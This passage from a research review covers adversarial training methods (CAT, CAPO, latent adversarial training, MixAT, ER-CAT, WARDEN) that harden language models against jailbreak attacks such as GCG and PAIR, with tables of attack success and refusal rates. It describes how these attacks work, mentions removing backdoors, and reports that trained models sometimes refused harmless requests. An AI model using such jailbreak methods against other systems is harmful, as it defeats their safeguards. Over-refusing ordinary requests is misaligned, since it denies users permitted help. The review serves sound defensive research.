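We can learn almost nothing about text from an attack that succeeds with no limit on its radius. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, ran unlimited attacks on ordinary models and on models they had trained to resist perturbations, and every model failed. They ran this test to check that their training had not merely blocked the gradients, as defensive distillation had done.

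### Adversarial training without a text attacker

Undecoded perturbations are mainly useful for adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it to give the right output anyway. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied this to the word embeddings of an LSTM. If s holds the embeddings of a text and y is its correct label, they compute the shift

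r = −ε · g / ‖g‖, with g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

and train the classifier to predict y from s + r as well as from s. This is the single step of the panda attack with an L2 limit instead of a limit on each number. The classifier could make the shift irrelevant by learning enormous embeddings, so they rescale the embeddings to a fixed spread.

They offered this only as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence, because the shifted embeddings match no words and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. On IMDB film reviews, it cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random shifts only cut it to 7.20%. A variant that also learned from unlabelled reviews reached 5.91%, compared with 6.78% for random shifts with the same data.

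The training also rearranged the embeddings. "Bad" had been the third-closest word to "good", but afterwards it was the nineteenth. Two words with opposite effects can't stay so close together if the classifier has to give the same answer after any small shift.

### Continuous adversarial training of language models

Eight years later, Xhonneux and colleagues used shifted embeddings as a defence for language models. Their training data contains harmful requests x, each with a safe reply s and a harmful reply h. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), first looks for the worst shift:

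δ* = the δ that maximises log p(h | x + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

It then updates the model's weights to minimise

average of [ log p(h | x + δ*) − log p(s | x + δ*) ] − average of log p(y | x′)

where the second average covers ordinary requests x′ and their normal answers y.

The search for δ* is a targeted attack like Carlini and Wagner's, but it caps the distance instead of minimising it, and it raises a probability instead of a margin. Suppose a model gives the safe reply a probability of 0.9 and the harmful reply 0.0001. The first bracket is then −9.1. If the worst shift changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the bracket rises to 0.4, and training lowers it again.

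The bracket has no lower limit, so training could keep making the harmful reply less likely indefinitely, and the easiest way to do that is to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore remove almost all of each part's effect on training once that part of the bracket passes a cutoff, and use the ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. A second version, CAPO, replaces the ordinary conversations with a loss that penalises departures from the model's original behaviour.

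The main advantage of CAT and CAPO is that they need less computation than the earlier method R2D2, which trained on real text using GCG, a token search related to HotFlip. R2D2 needed 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO need 20. Over the whole training run, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000.

The next table shows how CAT affected four small models. The GCG attack adds an optimised string to a request, and the PAIR attack uses another language model to reword the request. Each percentage is based on 40 requests.

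| Model | GCG succeeds: before | after | PAIR succeeds: before | after | Harmless requests answered: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 97.5% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% | 95% |

Robustness to shifted embeddings clearly carried over to real text, at least for GCG. The shifts were necessary, because the same kind of fine-tuning without them hardly changed GCG's success rate. PAIR was much harder to stop. PAIR's reworded requests can differ from the original in length and in every word, so they may be far from the region that the training covered.

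Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. They suggest using continuous attacks, which need less compute, to estimate the result of GCG. That may be premature, because their p-value of 0.0075 is what one would expect from only four data points, and the models were all versions of Gemma.

Their checks on over-refusal are more convincing. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly written as commands, and the R2D2 model had learned to refuse commands in general, including "Tell me a story". Standard benchmarks did not detect this because they test models without chat formatting. With chat formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions, and one of the continuously trained models refused 217.

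### Perturbing hidden states

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split a model into a part f that turns text into hidden states and a part g that turns hidden states into an answer. They look for a limited shift δ that makes g(f(x) + δ) produce the harmful reply, then train the model to give the safe reply despite the shift. In practice, they shift the hidden states at several layers at once, with a separate limit for each layer, and only at the prompt's token positions.

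Sheshadri and colleagues expected hidden states to represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so that one shift could stand for many different wordings. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it. On Llama 3 8B, training with shifts to both embeddings and hidden states cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Training the model to refuse harmful requests without any shifts gave success rates of 3.9% for GCG and 14.3% for PAIR. The experiment on Llama 3 had no version with shifted embeddings alone, so we can't tell how much the hidden states added. On Llama 2, where they made that comparison, adding the hidden states gave the best average robustness.

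The training reduced ordinary performance only slightly. Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The training took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, though only about 36 times less computing time. The reported attack success rates may be too high, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. Even so, the researchers could find working jailbreaks by hand.

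Shifting a model's hidden states directly, instead of changing its input text, is useful when nobody knows which text is dangerous. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its prompt contains a secret trigger, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't put it in the training data. A shift in the hidden states may produce the same bad behaviour without the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training against such shifts removed backdoors more effectively than the standard method alone.

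Two papers from July 2026 extend the approach. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* builds on latent adversarial training and on a fine-tuning method that changes hidden states along only a few directions. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* replaces harmful requests with statements from a personality questionnaire. The shifts push the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to disagree anyway.

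### Moving the region to where the attacks are

The weakness against rewording led to methods that combine real text with continuous shifts. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) takes persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests and shifts their embeddings. The shifts are no larger than in CAT, but they start from text that an attacker might actually write.

Dékány and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts the model as broken if any of seven attacks on a request works. The table gives their results for Zephyr 7B, along with the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding test questions that the model answered.

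| Training | At least one attack works | Harmless but risky-sounding questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (real text) | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent, two versions | 97.5% and 52.5% | 93.2% and 38.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and shifts, separately | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |

CAT looks much weaker here than in its own evaluation. GCG succeeded on only 12.5% of requests, but PAIR succeeded on 55%, and an attacker needs only one method that works. Most of MixAT's improvement comes from using both kinds of training data. Applying the shifts to the paraphrases, instead of training on the two separately, reduced broken requests only from nine to six out of 40. It also made the model less likely to refuse harmless questions.

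The figures for latent training should be treated with some caution, since Dékány and colleagues retrained those models. On Llama 3, their retrained version failed on 67.5% of requests, while the version that Sheshadri's group had released failed on 40%. MixAT also had a drawback on Llama 3, as the share of harmless but risky-sounding questions that the model answered fell from 98% to 40%.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, divide the problem into two errors. The search for the worst shift may be too weak, or the training requests may not represent what people will write. Most research has tried to improve the search, but a better search around the same requests doesn't help when a request is translated or put in a different tense. Their method uses a diffusion language model to generate varied requests that could lead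 to a given harmful reply, then applies continuous shifts to them. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods achieved.

They also prove that the expected loss on real requests differs from the loss on generated ones by at most 2Mη, where M is the largest possible size of the loss and η, between 0 and 1, measures how far the generated requests are from the real distribution. The proof is correct, but the bound may not be very useful in practice. Two losses between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M, so the bound is informative only if η is well below 1. This is hard to check for something as varied as human language.

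### Why shifted embeddings help at all

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why training on vectors that match no text should protect against attacks made of text. They study a much simpler system, a linear transformer that sees N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the next answer. The attacker may change the inputs of M examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding shifts of up to ε, the expected error is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

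(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The smallest is σₘᵢₙ. If the embedding matrix stays the same, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound on the error from attacks on the original inputs.

This shows that protection can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it doesn't yet explain the results on language models. The inputs in the simple system are continuous, so the attacker never has to jump from one word to another. The bound also barely changes when ε is small. If the smallest singular value were 1, the radius of 0.05 used in the experiments would lower the term by less than 0.001%. Real embedding matrices have different singular values, so this only illustrates how quickly ε⁴ shrinks.

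The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful. Fu and Wang therefore extend CAT with a penalty for uneven singular values and call the result ER-CAT. The table shows GCG's success rate and how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model.

| Model | GCG: untrained | CAT | ER-CAT | Answers preferred: untrained | CAT | ER-CAT |
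|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

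After CAT, the judge preferred Mistral's answers only 15.8% of the time, down from 91.0%. Few developers would accept such a large drop in quality to resist one kind of attack.

ER-CAT's improvement on Vicuna and Mistral may have little to do with singular values. Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight should preserve more of the model's original quality. Changing the strength of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect. They give no results for CAT with a safety weight of 0.1 and no penalty, a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

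*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same shifts but changes how much each training example counts. Its method, WARDEN, weights an example with loss L in proportion to exp(L/τ), so the model learns most from the attacks it handles worst. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, τ = 10 gives weights of 45% and 55%, while τ = 1 gives 12% and 88%. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

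On Mistral 7B, WARDEN reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to about 5.7% for CAT, with little loss in general ability. On Zephyr 7B, it cut the attacks' success rate against CAPO from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3 8B, one version stopped every attack, but the model began refusing 35% of harmless requests. With another version, the model still answered all harmless requests, but 4.5% of the attacks succeeded.
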